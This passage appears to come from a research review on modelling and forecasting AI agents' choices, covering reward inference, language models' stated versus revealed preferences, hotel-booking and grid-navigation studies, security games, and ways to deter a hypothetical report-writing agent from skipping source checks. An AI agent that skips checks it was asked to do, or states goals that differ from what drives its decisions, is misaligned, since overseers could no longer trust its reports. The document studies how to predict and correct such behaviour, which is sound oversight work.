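Large mismatches between the model and the agent can clearly do great harm, and small ones sometimes can too. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that, when actions vary continuously, an arbitrarily small error in the model can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward. The proof uses an agent that differs from the model only at the exact actions in the data, which is unlikely to happen by accident.

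They then proved a more encouraging result. Let θ be the numbers that describe the agent's reward function. On average over possible sets of data,

(squared error in θ) ≤ (2/c) × (divergence between the agent's choices and the model's).

The divergence is the relative entropy between the two sets of choice probabilities, averaged over the situations the agent meets. The constant c measures how sharply the likelihood of an action falls as θ moves away from its best-fitting value. The result requires c to be positive for both the agent and the model. Roughly, this means that if raising a reward makes an option less attractive, raising it further cannot make the option more attractive again.

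Hong and colleagues also proved that, for a short-sighted agent, the divergence is at most proportional to the error in the discount. This is compatible with Skalse and Abate's result, which applies to a different problem. If a reward function can shift value freely between now and later, some changes to it don't affect the agent's choices at all. The likelihood is flat along those changes, so c cannot be above zero. Hong and colleagues also assume that the data identify a single best θ. An analyst can meet these conditions by describing the agent's goal with a few numbers that each affect its choices.

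Even then, the guarantee may be too loose to be useful. With five actions, rewards of at most 1 and discounts of 0.8 and 0.9, the formula limits the divergence to 50. A divergence that large would mean the model typically underestimated the probability of the agent's actions by a factor of more than a billion billion.

The experimental results were more reassuring than the formula. The researchers simulated agents that were short-sighted, had false beliefs about their surroundings, or were still learning. In each case, small errors in the model led to small errors in the inferred reward. Each environment had only one unknown number, such as the position of a landing pad.

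They also trained a program to imitate ten people steering a simulated spacecraft, and used it as the agent. The inferred landing position became more accurate as the model of the agent improved. But each improved model was a mixture of near-optimal play and the imitation program itself, so each improvement brought the model directly closer to the agent's actual behaviour. Accuracy may not improve when an analyst replaces one wrong assumption with another.

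### Costs implied by language models' decisions

A language model can also generate a description of its goals, which an analyst can compare with the goals fitted to its choices. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang et al., 2026) makes this comparison for medical decisions. It tests GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on cases of heart disease, diabetes, childhood fever and infant crying. In each case the model can diagnose the illness, rule it out or defer the decision.

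The researchers asked the model separately for its decision and its estimate of the probability of illness, p. They needed the estimate because the same decision can imply different goals. If p is 20 per cent, a perfect optimiser that diagnoses the illness instead of ruling it out must consider a missed illness more than four times as bad as a false alarm. If p is 50 per cent, it only has to consider a missed illness worse than a false alarm.

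They gave each option an expected cost:

- diagnosing the illness costs (1 − p) × the cost of a false alarm
- ruling it out costs p × the cost of a missed illness
- deferring has a fixed cost

They then fitted a softmax rule by maximum likelihood, treating costs as negative values. They could not estimate the size of the costs separately from β using the choices alone, so they set β to 1 and reported only ratios between costs.

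The next table shows how often each set of costs, combined with the model's estimates of p, predicted its decision.

| Model | Costs the model stated for the task | Costs it stated for the specific case | Costs fitted to its decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 28.0% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 57.9% | 74.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 32.4% | 73.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 60.4% | 61.3% |

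The models' statements usually gave missed illnesses more weight, relative to false alarms, than their decisions implied. For three of the four models, the fitted costs described the decisions much better than either statement did. This comparison favours the fitted costs because they were estimated from the same decisions they were tested on. Some models also deferred in almost every case on some tasks, which suggests that deferring carries a low penalty for them but reveals little about how they weigh the two kinds of error against each other.

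The mismatch does not prove that the models misreport their goals. The fit assumes that a model weighs costs by probability and then applies the softmax rule. If a model decides in some other way, the fitted costs may be wrong and its statement accurate. In the researchers' check, random errors of about 10 per cent in the estimates of p changed the median cost ratios by at most 2.5 per cent, but this check would not reveal an estimate that is always too high or too low.

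The fitted costs also changed with the prompt. When the question included the models' own earlier estimates of p, the models deferred less often, as if the cost of deferring had risen, and their decisions became more consistent. For GPT-5 with high reasoning, the newly fitted costs matched every decision.

An analyst can try to create the tasks with known goals that Shah and colleagues needed by stating the goal in the prompt, but still has to check whether the agent has adopted it. When Yamin and colleagues told the models which costs to use and fitted their decisions again, the cost ratios usually moved towards the stated ones, but often stopped short or went too far. For GPT-5, they moved in the wrong direction in 12.5 per cent of settings with high reasoning and 25 per cent with minimal reasoning.

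## How well fitted models predict AI agents in new situations

A model that fits an agent's past choices may still predict its next ones badly. Researchers have tested fitted models on data increasingly unlike the original: more questions of the same kind, longer menus, different games, and behaviour that involves no explicit choice between outcomes.

### More questions of the same kind

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked seven language models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, which of two outcomes they preferred. The outcomes came from four domains: three involved saving lives (of followers of different religions, different animal species, or people of different countries), and the fourth consisted of political policies. For each model and domain, the researchers held out 5 per cent of the pairs and used the rest to fit a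 value to every outcome, assuming normally distributed noise. The fitted values predicted 94.4 per cent of the held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9 per cent for every model and domain.

This test is easy because the outcomes in a held-out pair also appeared in other pairs, so the fitted model never had to value a new outcome. Many of the choices were probably also clear-cut. In the religion domain, the three favourite outcomes of all seven AI models each saved 1,000 people and their three least favourite each saved one, so counting lives would often give the right answer. Accuracy averaged 98.6 per cent in that domain and 92.1 per cent for policies, which have no such numbers to compare.

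### Longer menus

*PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) tested whether values fitted to choices between two hotels would predict choices among five. The study gave 28 language models booking tasks based on 179 real hotels in New York. It fitted a softmax rule to each model's two-hotel choices, treating a hotel's value as a weighted sum of features such as its review score and the logarithm of its price. Five of the models then chose from new lists of five hotels, with each list shown in two orders.

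| Model | Chose the hotel with the highest fitted value | Chose one of the top two by fitted value | Chose the first hotel listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 52.2% | 84.2% | 10.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 50.7% | 78.0% | 1.8% |
| Mistral-Nemo 12B | 46.7% | 67.7% | 55.5% |
| Phi-4 Mini | 44.3% | 69.8% | 6.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.3% | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| Random choice | 20% | 40% | 20% |

The fitted values predicted every model's choices much better than chance. But for Mistral-Nemo 12B and Llama 3.1 8B, always predicting the first hotel listed would have been more accurate.

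Under the softmax rule, the weights should stay the same when options are added, because extra options do not change the odds between the original ones. When Kireyev refitted the rule to the five-hotel choices, the weight on the logarithm of price went from −5.71 to −3.49 for Gemma 2 9B and from −1.59 to −2.61 for Qwen3 4B. Both models still preferred cheaper hotels, but Gemma's preference was weaker and Qwen's was stronger. The two-hotel fit can therefore rank the five hotels fairly well and still give the wrong probabilities.

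Five of the 28 models, all small, mostly chose whichever hotel was listed first. At a sampling temperature of 0, Llama 3.2 1B did so every time, and Mistral 7B, Qwen3 0.6B, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B did so in 88 to 99.5 per cent of cases. At a temperature of 0.7, four of the five still chose the first hotel at least 89 per cent of the time. Qwen3 0.6B dropped to 52 per cent, but the hotels' features explained very little of its choices, so the extra randomness had not revealed an underlying preference.

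Two models that did respond to the features were also tested at temperature 0.7. If temperature were the same as 1/β, their weights should have shrunk. Qwen3 4B's price weight shrank slightly, from −1.59 to −1.42, but Gemma 3 4B's nearly doubled, from −1.33 to −2.51.

Changing the prompt altered how much the language models seemed willing to pay for quality. Dividing the weight on review score by the weight on price cancels β and gives the amount a model would pay for one more point on a ten-point review scale. For Gemma 2 9B, this amount rose from $70 to $215 when the prompt asked it to book for a value-conscious client. For Phi-4 Mini, it fell from $1,020 to $147 when the model reasoned before choosing. The models' ranking by this amount was more stable than the amounts were.

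A forecaster also cannot use a fit from one AI model to predict the choices of a related one. At a typical price of $250 a night, GPT-5.4 would pay $107 for the extra review point, GPT-5.4 Mini would pay $222, and GPT-5.4 Nano would pay $500.

### Different questions and different games

Predictions can carry over to unfamiliar questions when the prompt states the goal and the forecaster has to infer only what the agent believes. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tested this in three domains: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Each case had one unknown with two possible answers, such as whether a patient had the disease. A range of language models answered 16 different questions about each case, some asking for a probability and others for a decision.

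They assumed that a single number, the model's degree of belief, underlay all 16 answers. For a yes-or-no decision, the log-odds of "yes" was a linear function of the log-odds of that belief. They inferred the belief from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

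A harder test used decisions worded differently from those used to fit the model. The prompt could set a probability above which to act, state how bad each kind of error would be, or offer a bet. Acting above a probability of one third, for instance, is equivalent to treating a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm. For the most capable agents, a model fitted to two of these framings still predicted decisions in the third well, even when the third came from a new domain. The predictions explained roughly 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in these agents' decisions, but were much worse for weaker agents.

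This result is the strongest evidence that a fitted model can predict new kinds of decision. But the forecaster needs the agent's answers to other questions about the same case. The prompts also supplied the goals, so the result does not show that inferred goals carry over equally well.

Abels and colleagues tested whether goals estimated in one setting predict choices in another. They used 15 established preference tests to estimate the weight three language models gave to their own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment. These estimates did not consistently predict how the language models played three games about shared resources and public goods, possibly because each test isolates one concern, whereas the games require trade-offs among several. Preference models fitted to play in one of the games had some predictive value in the others.

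### From preferences to effort

An agent that values an outcome should work harder when good work makes that outcome more likely. Zhou and Ackerman used this to test whether their fitted values would predict how hard an agent works, and not only which outcomes it chooses.

The seven models wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations. The prompt described each task as a competition in which a sponsor had promised to fund a particular outcome if the model's text won. For each comparison, a model wrote one text for an outcome from the top third of its ranking and another for an outcome from the bottom third. Three other language models then judged which text was better without knowing what the sponsor had promised.

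The text written for the preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the comparisons that did not end in a tie (95 per cent interval 48.7 to 53.6). None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear effect. Larger differences in fitted value did not produce a clear effect either, nor did letting the models reason first, which the researchers tried on the essays. The models produced no better work for preferred outcomes than for a standard prompt in which the outcome was funding for children's healthcare.

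The same procedure did detect other influences on quality. Texts won 76.8 per cent of the time when the prompt urged the model to do its best, with a clear effect in 25 of the 28 combinations. Texts won 61.2 per cent of the time when the prompt called the model "world-class" instead of "skilled". Texts written for a harmful outcome won only 40.5 per cent of the time against texts with no sponsor. So the models could have written better, and what the sponsor promised sometimes affected their work.

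More than half of the main comparisons were ties, so the comparisons could have missed small differences in quality. The models may also have doubted that the sponsor existed. Whichever explanation is right, a forecaster who treated the fitted values as general goals would have predicted an effect that did not appear. Zhou and Ackerman note that an earlier study by Slama and colleagues found that models' preferences matched the donation advice they gave and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks.

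### Predicting moves from a known goal

A forecaster who knows an agent's goal can try to work out its actions from that goal. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this for GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. The model saw a complete map of a grid and moved one square at a time towards a goal. The researchers varied the grid's size and wall density, and counted how often the model's move lay on a shortest route.

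Accuracy fell from 97.3 per cent of moves in the smallest grids, with seven squares to a side, to 78.7 per cent in the largest, with 15. It also fell from 100 per cent in open grids to 66.6 per cent in mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference.

The goal therefore predicts most moves, but a noise level estimated on easy grids will be wrong for hard ones. If we simplify each move to a choice between one right and one wrong option whose values differ by 1, the model's accuracy implies a β of 3.6 in the smallest grids and 1.3 in the largest. Using a β of 3.6 for the largest grids would predict that 2.7 per cent of moves are wrong, but the actual figure was 21.3 per cent.

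Objects irrelevant to the goal also affected the model's moves. In one set of grids, the model had to fetch a key to open a door, and it always succeeded. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs. Of its few moves off a shortest route, 75 per cent went towards the key. A forecaster who gave the key no value would wrongly treat these mistakes as random.

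Some of GPT-OSS-20B's mistakes might be sensible given an inaccurate internal map of the grid. To test this, the researchers trained a separate network to reconstruct the map from the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real map were right on the reconstructed one. Some of this agreement would occur by chance, because two of the four possible moves often lie on a shortest route. Over all moves, the real map fit the model's choices better, with about 87 per cent of moves right on it compared with 82.5 per cent on the reconstruction.

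In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) inferred values from the moves instead of assuming them. They recorded 3,194 moves by the same language model on a single nine-by-nine grid with a key, a locked door and a goal. The value of each situation was a weighted sum of the model's activations in that situation. A softmax rule with β = 1 gave each of the four possible moves a probability based on the values of the situations they would lead to.

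The fitted rule predicted 45.2 per cent of the moves in situations not used to fit it. When the model had to move without reasoning first, a separately fitted rule predicted 29.2 per cent. Guessing at random among the four directions would predict 25 per cent. The moves made without reasoning were unevenly spread over the directions, so always guessing the most common one might have predicted them just as well.

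Despite the low accuracy, the method can fit a regular policy. In a separate test on grids with four rooms, training the same kind of rule on optimal moves instead of the model's own raised its accuracy from 45.4 to 96.0 per cent. For this agent, assuming that it takes a shortest route might give better forecasts than inferring values from its moves. In Arghal and colleagues' grids with a key and a door, 98.7 per cent of the same model's moves were optimal, although those grids may have been easier.

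The gap in the paper's title is the value an agent loses by not taking the move that is best given its inferred beliefs and values. The average gap fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 afterwards, even though the model's position became harder to read from its activations. Reasoning seems to have made the moves more consistent with the fitted values without making the model more certain of where it was. But the calculation relies on a rule that mispredicted more than half of the held-out moves, so it is weak evidence about any single decision.

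The written reasoning was a better guide to the next move. Okcu and colleagues interrupted the model at many points in its reasoning and asked for an immediate answer. The move it eventually made had an average probability of 35 per cent in the first tenth of the reasoning and 92 per cent in the last quarter. Its preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through. When the researchers replaced the reasoning with text from a different decision, the model usually favoured the move that went with the new text. A forecaster who can read the reasoning as it appears may therefore predict the next move better than one who knows only the goal.

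### The limit on what behaviour can reveal

These experiments don't show whether better data or a better fitting method would solve the problem. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, prove that in some cases neither would. They start from favourable assumptions: the agent always takes the action it expects to give the best result, it has learned exactly what each action leads to in its training environment, and the observer knows both its goal and the results of every action there. They then consider what happens when the environment changes.

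In their example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, here called X and Y, and wants to cure as many patients as possible. Blood pressure also affects recovery. The training data look like this, with every figure a share of all patients:

| Blood pressure in training | Cured by X | Cured by Y |
|---|---|---|
| High (40% of patients) | 20% | 40% |
| Low (60% of patients) | 20% | 20% |
| Total | 40% | 60% |

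In training, the system chooses Y. Suppose it then treats patients who also take a second drug that keeps their blood pressure high. The 40 per cent whose blood pressure would have been high anyway respond as before. The other 60 per cent are now in a condition absent from the training data. They may not respond like the first group, because a hidden factor such as fitness could affect both blood pressure and recovery.

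The system might believe that Y would cure all of these patients and X none of them, and so expect Y to cure 100 per cent of patients overall and X 20 per cent. Or it might believe that X would cure all of them and Y none, and so expect 80 per cent from X and 40 per cent from Y. Both beliefs fit everything it learned in training, but the first would lead it to choose Y and the second X. An observer therefore cannot rule out either choice, however much training data there is.

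Bellot and colleagues give the exact condition for ruling out an action. In this example, the observer can rule out X only if

(share with high pressure cured by Y) − (share with high pressure cured by X) > share with low pressure.

The left side is 20 per cent and the right side is 60 per cent. X could be ruled out if more than two thirds of the training patients had had high blood pressure and the treatments had worked equally well among them. Forecasts are safer when the new conditions were common in training.

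The researchers then relax their assumptions. The next table shows the smallest advantage, on a scale from −1 to 1, that each treatment could have over the other in the system's view. An observer can rule out one treatment only if the other's figure is above zero.

| What the observer can assume | Smallest advantage of Y over X | Smallest advantage of X over Y |
|---|---|---|
| The system learned the training environment exactly | −0.40 | −0.80 |
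| Its learned probabilities may be off by up to 0.1 in total | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| It pursues its own measure of health, which agrees with at least 90% of real recoveries | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| The system knows that blood pressure will change, but not how | −1 | −1 |

The result in the last row holds for any training data. If the system knows only that some part of its environment will change in an unspecified way, its past behaviour does not rule out any action.

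Watching the agent in several environments can narrow the range, as can knowing which factors affect which others. If the system also learns that 90 per cent of its new patients have high blood pressure, but not why, the smallest advantage of Y over X among those patients rises from −1 to about −0.55, which still doesn't rule out X.

These are the worst cases among all sets of beliefs that fit the data. A real system might well expect the new patients to respond like the old ones. The capable models in Smolin and Wilder's study were predictable in new domains, but the theorem shows that this predictability must come from something other than the recorded behaviour, such as knowledge of how similar systems generalise.

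### What noise adds

Bellot and colleagues allow for imperfect choice by assuming that the agent reliably rejects an option only if another is better by more than a set margin. Suppose 80 per cent of the training patients had high blood pressure and the treatments worked equally well among them. Y would then be better than X by at least 0.2, and a perfect optimiser would never choose X. But if the agent can overlook differences of up to 0.3, the observer cannot rule X out. Under a softmax rule with β = 5, the agent could choose X up to 27 per cent of the time.

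Noise also makes it harder to learn from the agent's first choices in the new environment. In the original example, Bellot and colleagues describe two complete sets of beliefs that fit the training data. Under one, Y is better by 0.6, and under the other, X is better by 0.4. Suppose an observer considers the two sets equally likely and then sees the agent choose Y once.

| Choice rule | Forecast of Y before any choice | Forecast of Y after one choice of Y |
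|---|---|---|
| Perfect optimiser | 50% | 100% |
| Softmax, β = 5 | 54% | 86% |
| Softmax, β = 1 | 52% | 55% |

The first forecasts are almost the same, but the uncertainty has different sources. The optimiser's choice is fixed but unknown to the observer, so one observation is enough to reveal it. At β = 1, most of the uncertainty comes from the agent's randomness and would remain even if the observer knew its beliefs. Forecasters who expect an agent to face a new environment should therefore run a few trials there if possible, and they will need more trials for a noisier agent.

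### Scoring a forecast

Accuracy depends only on which action gets the highest probability, so *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games* (2013) scores models by likelihood instead. The log score is the logarithm of the likelihood, and scores closer to zero are better.

Suppose the report-writing agent produces 100 new reports. It checks every source (A) in 87 of them, checks a sample (B) in 12 and skips the checks (C) in one. The table compares three forecasts. The last comes from an earlier log, in which the agent chose A in 85 per cent of reports, B in 13 per cent and C in 2 per cent.

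| Forecast | A | B | C | Log score | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, β = 2 | 88% | 12% | 0.0005% | −48.7 | 0.0002 |
| The same, with random choice 1% of the time | 87.5% | 12.1% | 0.3% | −42.6 | 0.0001 |
| Frequencies in the earlier log | 85% | 13% | 2% | −42.5 | 0.0006 |

All three forecasts have the same accuracy, 87 per cent, because each makes A the most likely action. By log score, the plain softmax model is clearly the worst. It does better than the earlier frequencies on the other 99 reports, but it loses 12.1 points on the single C, where the frequencies lose only 3.9. Allowing for occasional random choices removes nearly all the difference.

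Squared error adds up the squared differences between the predicted and actual shares, and here it ranks the plain softmax model above the earlier frequencies. *How to Evaluate Behavioral Models* (d'Eon, Greenwood and colleagues, 2023) sets out principles that a measure of error should satisfy and recommends squared error for models of human behaviour. One surprising action cannot dominate squared error, whereas the log score is more sensitive to such actions. That sensitivity makes the log score the better main measure when the rare action is the harmful one, as skipping the checks is.

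A model can score well overall and still forecast rare actions badly, so forecasters should check those forecasts separately. A model is well calibrated if the actions it gives a 1 per cent probability happen about 1 per cent of the time. Since each action is rare, the practical test is to add up the probabilities from many such forecasts and compare the sum with the number of times the actions occurred. If a model gives skipping a probability of 0.18 per cent on each of 2,000 reports, it predicts between three and four skips, and twenty would show that it is badly wrong. Seeing no skips is weaker evidence, because even if reports are independent, it takes about 300 without a skip to be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 1 per cent.

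Any score needs a simple baseline for comparison. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) measures the difference between experts' error in forecasting experimental results and a simple model's error. For an AI agent, the obvious baseline is how often it took each action before. In the bluffing game, each model's usual bluff rate predicted new choices at least as well as QRE. Other simple baselines predict that the agent will repeat its previous action or that it will choose the first option listed. The first-option baseline beat the fitted values for two of Kireyev's models.

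An agent's own randomness also limits how accurate any forecast can be. If the agent follows the softmax rule with β = 1 in the running example, even someone who knows the rule exactly will predict its choice correctly only 73 per cent of the time. Repeating the same situation shows how much of a model's error comes from this randomness and how much from faults in the model.

Forecasters should test a fitted model on choices that differ from the fitting data in the same ways the agent's future work will. Holding out random choices tests only whether the model can fill gaps in familiar data. To learn whether it will work on longer menus or in a new environment, the forecaster has to hold out whole menus or environments. A forecast based on past frequencies can't account for such changes, so a model of the agent's goals and errors has the most to add in these tests.

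## How the model changes the choice of intervention

An intervention that works under one model of an agent's choices may do nothing under another.

### Three ways to discourage an option

Suppose a user wants the report-writing agent to stop skipping the checks (option C). The user could impose a delayed penalty of 5, impose an immediate penalty of 2, or remove the option. The table shows how often the agent would skip the checks under three of the models from earlier sections.

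| Intervention | Softmax, β = 1 | Myopic | Tremble, random 40.5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.18% | 100% | 13.5% |
| Later penalty of 5 | 0.001% | 100% | 13.5% |
| Immediate cost of 2 | 0.02% | 0% | 13.5% |
| Remove C | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Under the softmax rule, both penalties reduce skipping, but skips are rare even without them. In 100,000 reports, the later penalty would prevent about 180 skips and the immediate penalty about 156.

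The myopic agent ignores the later penalty, however large it is. The immediate penalty lowers the immediate value of C from 6 to 4, which is less than the 5 it gets from checking a sample (B), so it switches to B. To get it to check every source (A), the user would have to add an immediate bonus of more than 3 to A.

Neither cost affects the agent that trembles, so only removing C helps. With C removed, the agent picks at random between two options instead of three when it trembles, so overall it chooses A 80 per cent of the time and B 20 per cent.

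### Choosing when several models fit

These three agents skip the checks at such different rates that even a short log would tell them apart. The choice is harder when several models fit the same log. Suppose the agent has chosen A in 73 per cent of reports, and B and C in 13.5 per cent each. At least three explanations fit:

- The agent is noisy. It follows the softmax rule with β = 1, but its values differ from the usual ones: B and C are equally good, and each is worth 1.7 less than A.
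- The agent lapses. It has the usual values and trembles, as in the table.
- The agent is sometimes short-sighted. In 13.5 per cent of reports it looks only at immediate value and chooses C. In another 13.5 per cent it gives later value half its weight and chooses B. Otherwise it chooses A.

The later penalty would cut skipping to 0.1 per cent if the agent is noisy, but would have no effect if it is short-sighted or lapses. The immediate penalty would cut skipping to 2.1 per cent if the agent is noisy and to zero if it is short-sighted, but would have no effect if it lapses.

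To compare the interventions, the user also has to consider what they cost. Let each skipped check cost the user 1 unit. Suppose that, per 100 reports, the later penalty costs 1 unit to run, the immediate cost 3, and removing C 8, because a few urgent reports really should go out unchecked. The total costs per 100 reports are then:

| Intervention | Noisy | Lapses | Sometimes short-sighted | Worst regret |
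|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.5 | 13.5 | 13.5 | 12.4 |
| Later penalty of 5 | 1.1 | 14.5 | 14.5 | 11.5 |
| Immediate cost of 2 | 5.1 | 16.5 | 3.0 | 8.5 |
| Remove C | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 6.9 |

Each explanation favours a different intervention. One way to choose between them is to weight the explanations by their probability. If the user thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the agent is noisy and a 20 per cent chance of each of the other two explanations, the later penalty has the lowest average loss, at 6.5 units, compared with 6.9 for the immediate cost and 8 for removal.

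The user can also choose the intervention with the smallest worst-case regret. Regret is how much worse an intervention turns out than the best one would have been under the true explanation. Removing C is the safest choice by this standard, with a regret of at most 6.9. This method needs no probabilities, but it depends heavily on which explanations the user lists, and adding a far-fetched one can change the answer.

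The user can also run a trial first. The best trial is the one whose results differ most between the explanations, which may not be the intervention that currently looks best. Here the immediate cost would distinguish all three explanations. It would leave C at 13.5 per cent if the agent lapses, nearly eliminate C if the agent is noisy, and double the share of B to 27 per cent if the agent is sometimes short-sighted. The later penalty wouldn't distinguish the last two explanations on the list.

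Given the probabilities above, trying the immediate cost for 100 reports would leave the user about half a unit worse off than using the later penalty. If the trial identified the right explanation, the user would save an average of 3.6 units on every further 100 reports. If the agent is noisy, the trial would also show how much a cost of known size affects its choices.

### Patrol schedules and human attackers

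Security researchers have tested this kind of choice most directly, using people as the attackers. In their games, a defender with too few guards to protect every target commits to a schedule that sets the probability that each target is guarded. The attacker has learned these probabilities by watching but doesn't know where the guards will be on the day. The attacker then chooses one target, so the defender's best schedule depends on how it expects the attacker to choose.

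Early systems of this kind, including one at Los Angeles International Airport, assumed that the attacker was a perfect optimiser. A later method, COBRA, allowed for some error by assuming that the attacker might choose any target whose expected payoff was within a set margin of the best. It planned for whichever of these choices would be worst for the defender, but gave targets outside the margin very little protection.

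Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues first published an alternative in 2011 and describe it in *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games* (2013). Their defender assumes that the attacker follows the softmax rule, then chooses the schedule with the best average result against those noisy choices. Under this assumption, every target has some chance of being attacked, so the defender cannot ignore any of them.

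They compared the methods in an online game with eight gates, modelled on the airport's eight terminals, and three guards. Players saw the probability of a guard at each gate, the reward for opening an unguarded one and the penalty for getting caught. At least 80 people played each version. The softmax defender did significantly better than COBRA in five of the seven sets of payoffs, and about as well or slightly better in the other two.

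One gate shows why the margin was a problem. Attackers there could gain only 1 but lose 10, so COBRA guarded it at most 5 per cent of the time. About 10 per cent of people attacked it anyway, and the defender lost 6 each time they found it unguarded.

In this experiment the optimiser model and the softmax rule predicted the most likely target equally well, and both were wrong about two thirds of the players. But the softmax rule's predictions were much closer to the actual share of attacks on each gate, which the defender needs to plan its schedule. Yang and colleagues also tested a defender that assumed every attacker would choose the best option according to prospect theory. It did worse than the softmax defender in all seven sets of payoffs.

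### A robust method and a better valuation

The softmax defender's lead lasted until 2012, when Pita, John and colleagues, in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, introduced a method called MATCH that needs no estimate of β. It limits how much the defender can lose from the attacker's mistakes. If the attacker gives up half a point by choosing a target other than the best one, the defender may lose at most half a point as a result. (The defender can set a stricter or looser ratio.)

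Pita and colleagues tested MATCH on 104 sets of payoffs with 363 people. It did significantly better than the softmax defender in 44 sets and significantly worse in six, with no clear difference in the other 54. In 83 of the 100 new sets, a statistical test rejected the softmax rule's forecast of how the attacks would divide among the gates.

A wrong β did not fully explain this. The researchers re-estimated β separately for 15 sets of payoffs and got values from 0.01 to 1.39. When people played against schedules based on the new estimates, MATCH still did significantly better in eight of the 15 and never significantly worse. The researchers had picked all 15 from games that MATCH already won, so this comparison favoured MATCH. Even so, the softmax forecast failed the statistical test in all 15.

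Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games* (2013), kept the softmax rule and changed the valuation. Instead of the expected payoff, their attacker values a target at

−9.85 × (probability of a guard) + 0.37 × reward + 0.15 × penalty,

where the penalty is a negative number. The researchers estimated the weights from the choices of 33 people.

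The two valuations can rank the same targets in opposite order. Suppose one gate has a guard 59 per cent of the time, with a reward of 8 and a penalty of −3. Another has a guard 5 per cent of the time, with a reward of 1 and a penalty of −10. Their expected payoffs are 1.51 and 0.45. With an earlier estimate of β = 0.76, the ordinary softmax rule makes the first gate 2.2 times as likely a target as the second. The new valuation makes the second gate 5.4 times as likely as the first, because it gives so much weight to avoiding a guard. A defender who switched to the new valuation would send more guards to the second gate.

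In a study of 547 people, the new defender, SU-BRQR, did significantly better than MATCH in 13 of 22 sets of payoffs and worse in one. But when Nguyen and colleagues gave MATCH the same valuation and tuned its ratio, SU-BRQR won only five games and MATCH won three. Much of the improvement therefore came from a more accurate valuation, which helped both methods.

SU-BRQR's lead over MATCH was also narrower against new attackers and in a new game. Against 27 people who were serving or had served in an elite unit of the Israeli Intelligence Corps, SU-BRQR won six times and lost three. In a game with 24 targets, it won eight times and lost three with the old weights, then won 11 and lost one after the researchers re-estimated the weights from that game.

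In repeated games, a fitted model can recommend a very poor intervention. In *A Game of Thrones* (2015), Kar, Fang and colleagues had people play poachers over five rounds in a park with 25 areas and nine rangers. The players avoided the most heavily guarded areas and chose ones with moderate to very low protection. But when the researchers fitted the weighted valuation to the first round, the weight on the probability of a ranger came out positive, which implies that poachers prefer areas where a ranger is more likely.

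Kar and colleagues prove that with a positive weight the best schedule never varies, so real poachers could easily avoid it. They trace the problem to how people perceive probabilities. They also found that poachers changed their behaviour after successes and failures, and that the early rounds covered too few situations to fit a reliable model. Their model, which addresses all three problems, protected the animals better in every round.

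Planning for a softmax attacker can also protect a defender who is wrong about how the attacker chooses. In the standard optimiser model, an attacker with two equally good targets chooses the one that hurts the defender less. Suppose the defender loses 1 if the first target is attacked and 5 if the second is. The model predicts a loss of 1, but an attacker who picks between the targets at random causes an average loss of 3.

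*Beyond Best Response* (Rahman, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) shows that such ties are common in computer networks, which often contain identical machines. In simulated attacks on two networks, a defender that planned for a softmax attacker did 46 to 175 per cent better than one that planned for a perfect optimiser. It also did better in all 144 scenarios in which the defender was wrong about the attacker. But these were simulations, and real attackers may depart from the model in other ways, as people did in the gate games.

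### What may not carry over to AI agents

A softmax rule fitted to a varied group of people partly describes differences between them, so it would understate how concentrated an attack by a thousand copies of one language model would be if most copies chose the same target.

The fitted weights may not apply to AI agents either. They come from the choices of people who judged the gates by simple cues, whereas the leading reasoning models that Ge and colleagues tested chose much like agents that maximise their average payoff.

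The argument for MATCH is weaker when data are plentiful. Security agencies rarely observe real attacks, but a developer can run a language model thousands of times in the same situation. These data can still go out of date when the prompt or the model changes.

Finally, the user of an AI agent has more possible interventions than the defender in these games, who can only move guards. The user can also rewrite the agent's instructions, present the options differently or replace the model.

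### What moves a shopping agent

Shopping experiments give more direct evidence about AI agents, because experimenters can randomly vary one feature of a product and see whether the agent's choice changes. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) tested Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in a mock online shop that showed eight products in two rows of four. They created 500 versions of the page for each of eight kinds of product, with random positions, prices, ratings, review counts and labels.

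The researchers fitted a softmax rule in which each feature adds to or subtracts from a product's value. The next table uses their estimates to show how five changes would affect a product that an agent buys 10 per cent of the time.

| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the price by 10% | 11.6% | 11.6% | 12.3% |
| Raise the rating by 0.1 | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
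| Move from the bottom row to the top | 27.4% | 24.0% | 13.5% |
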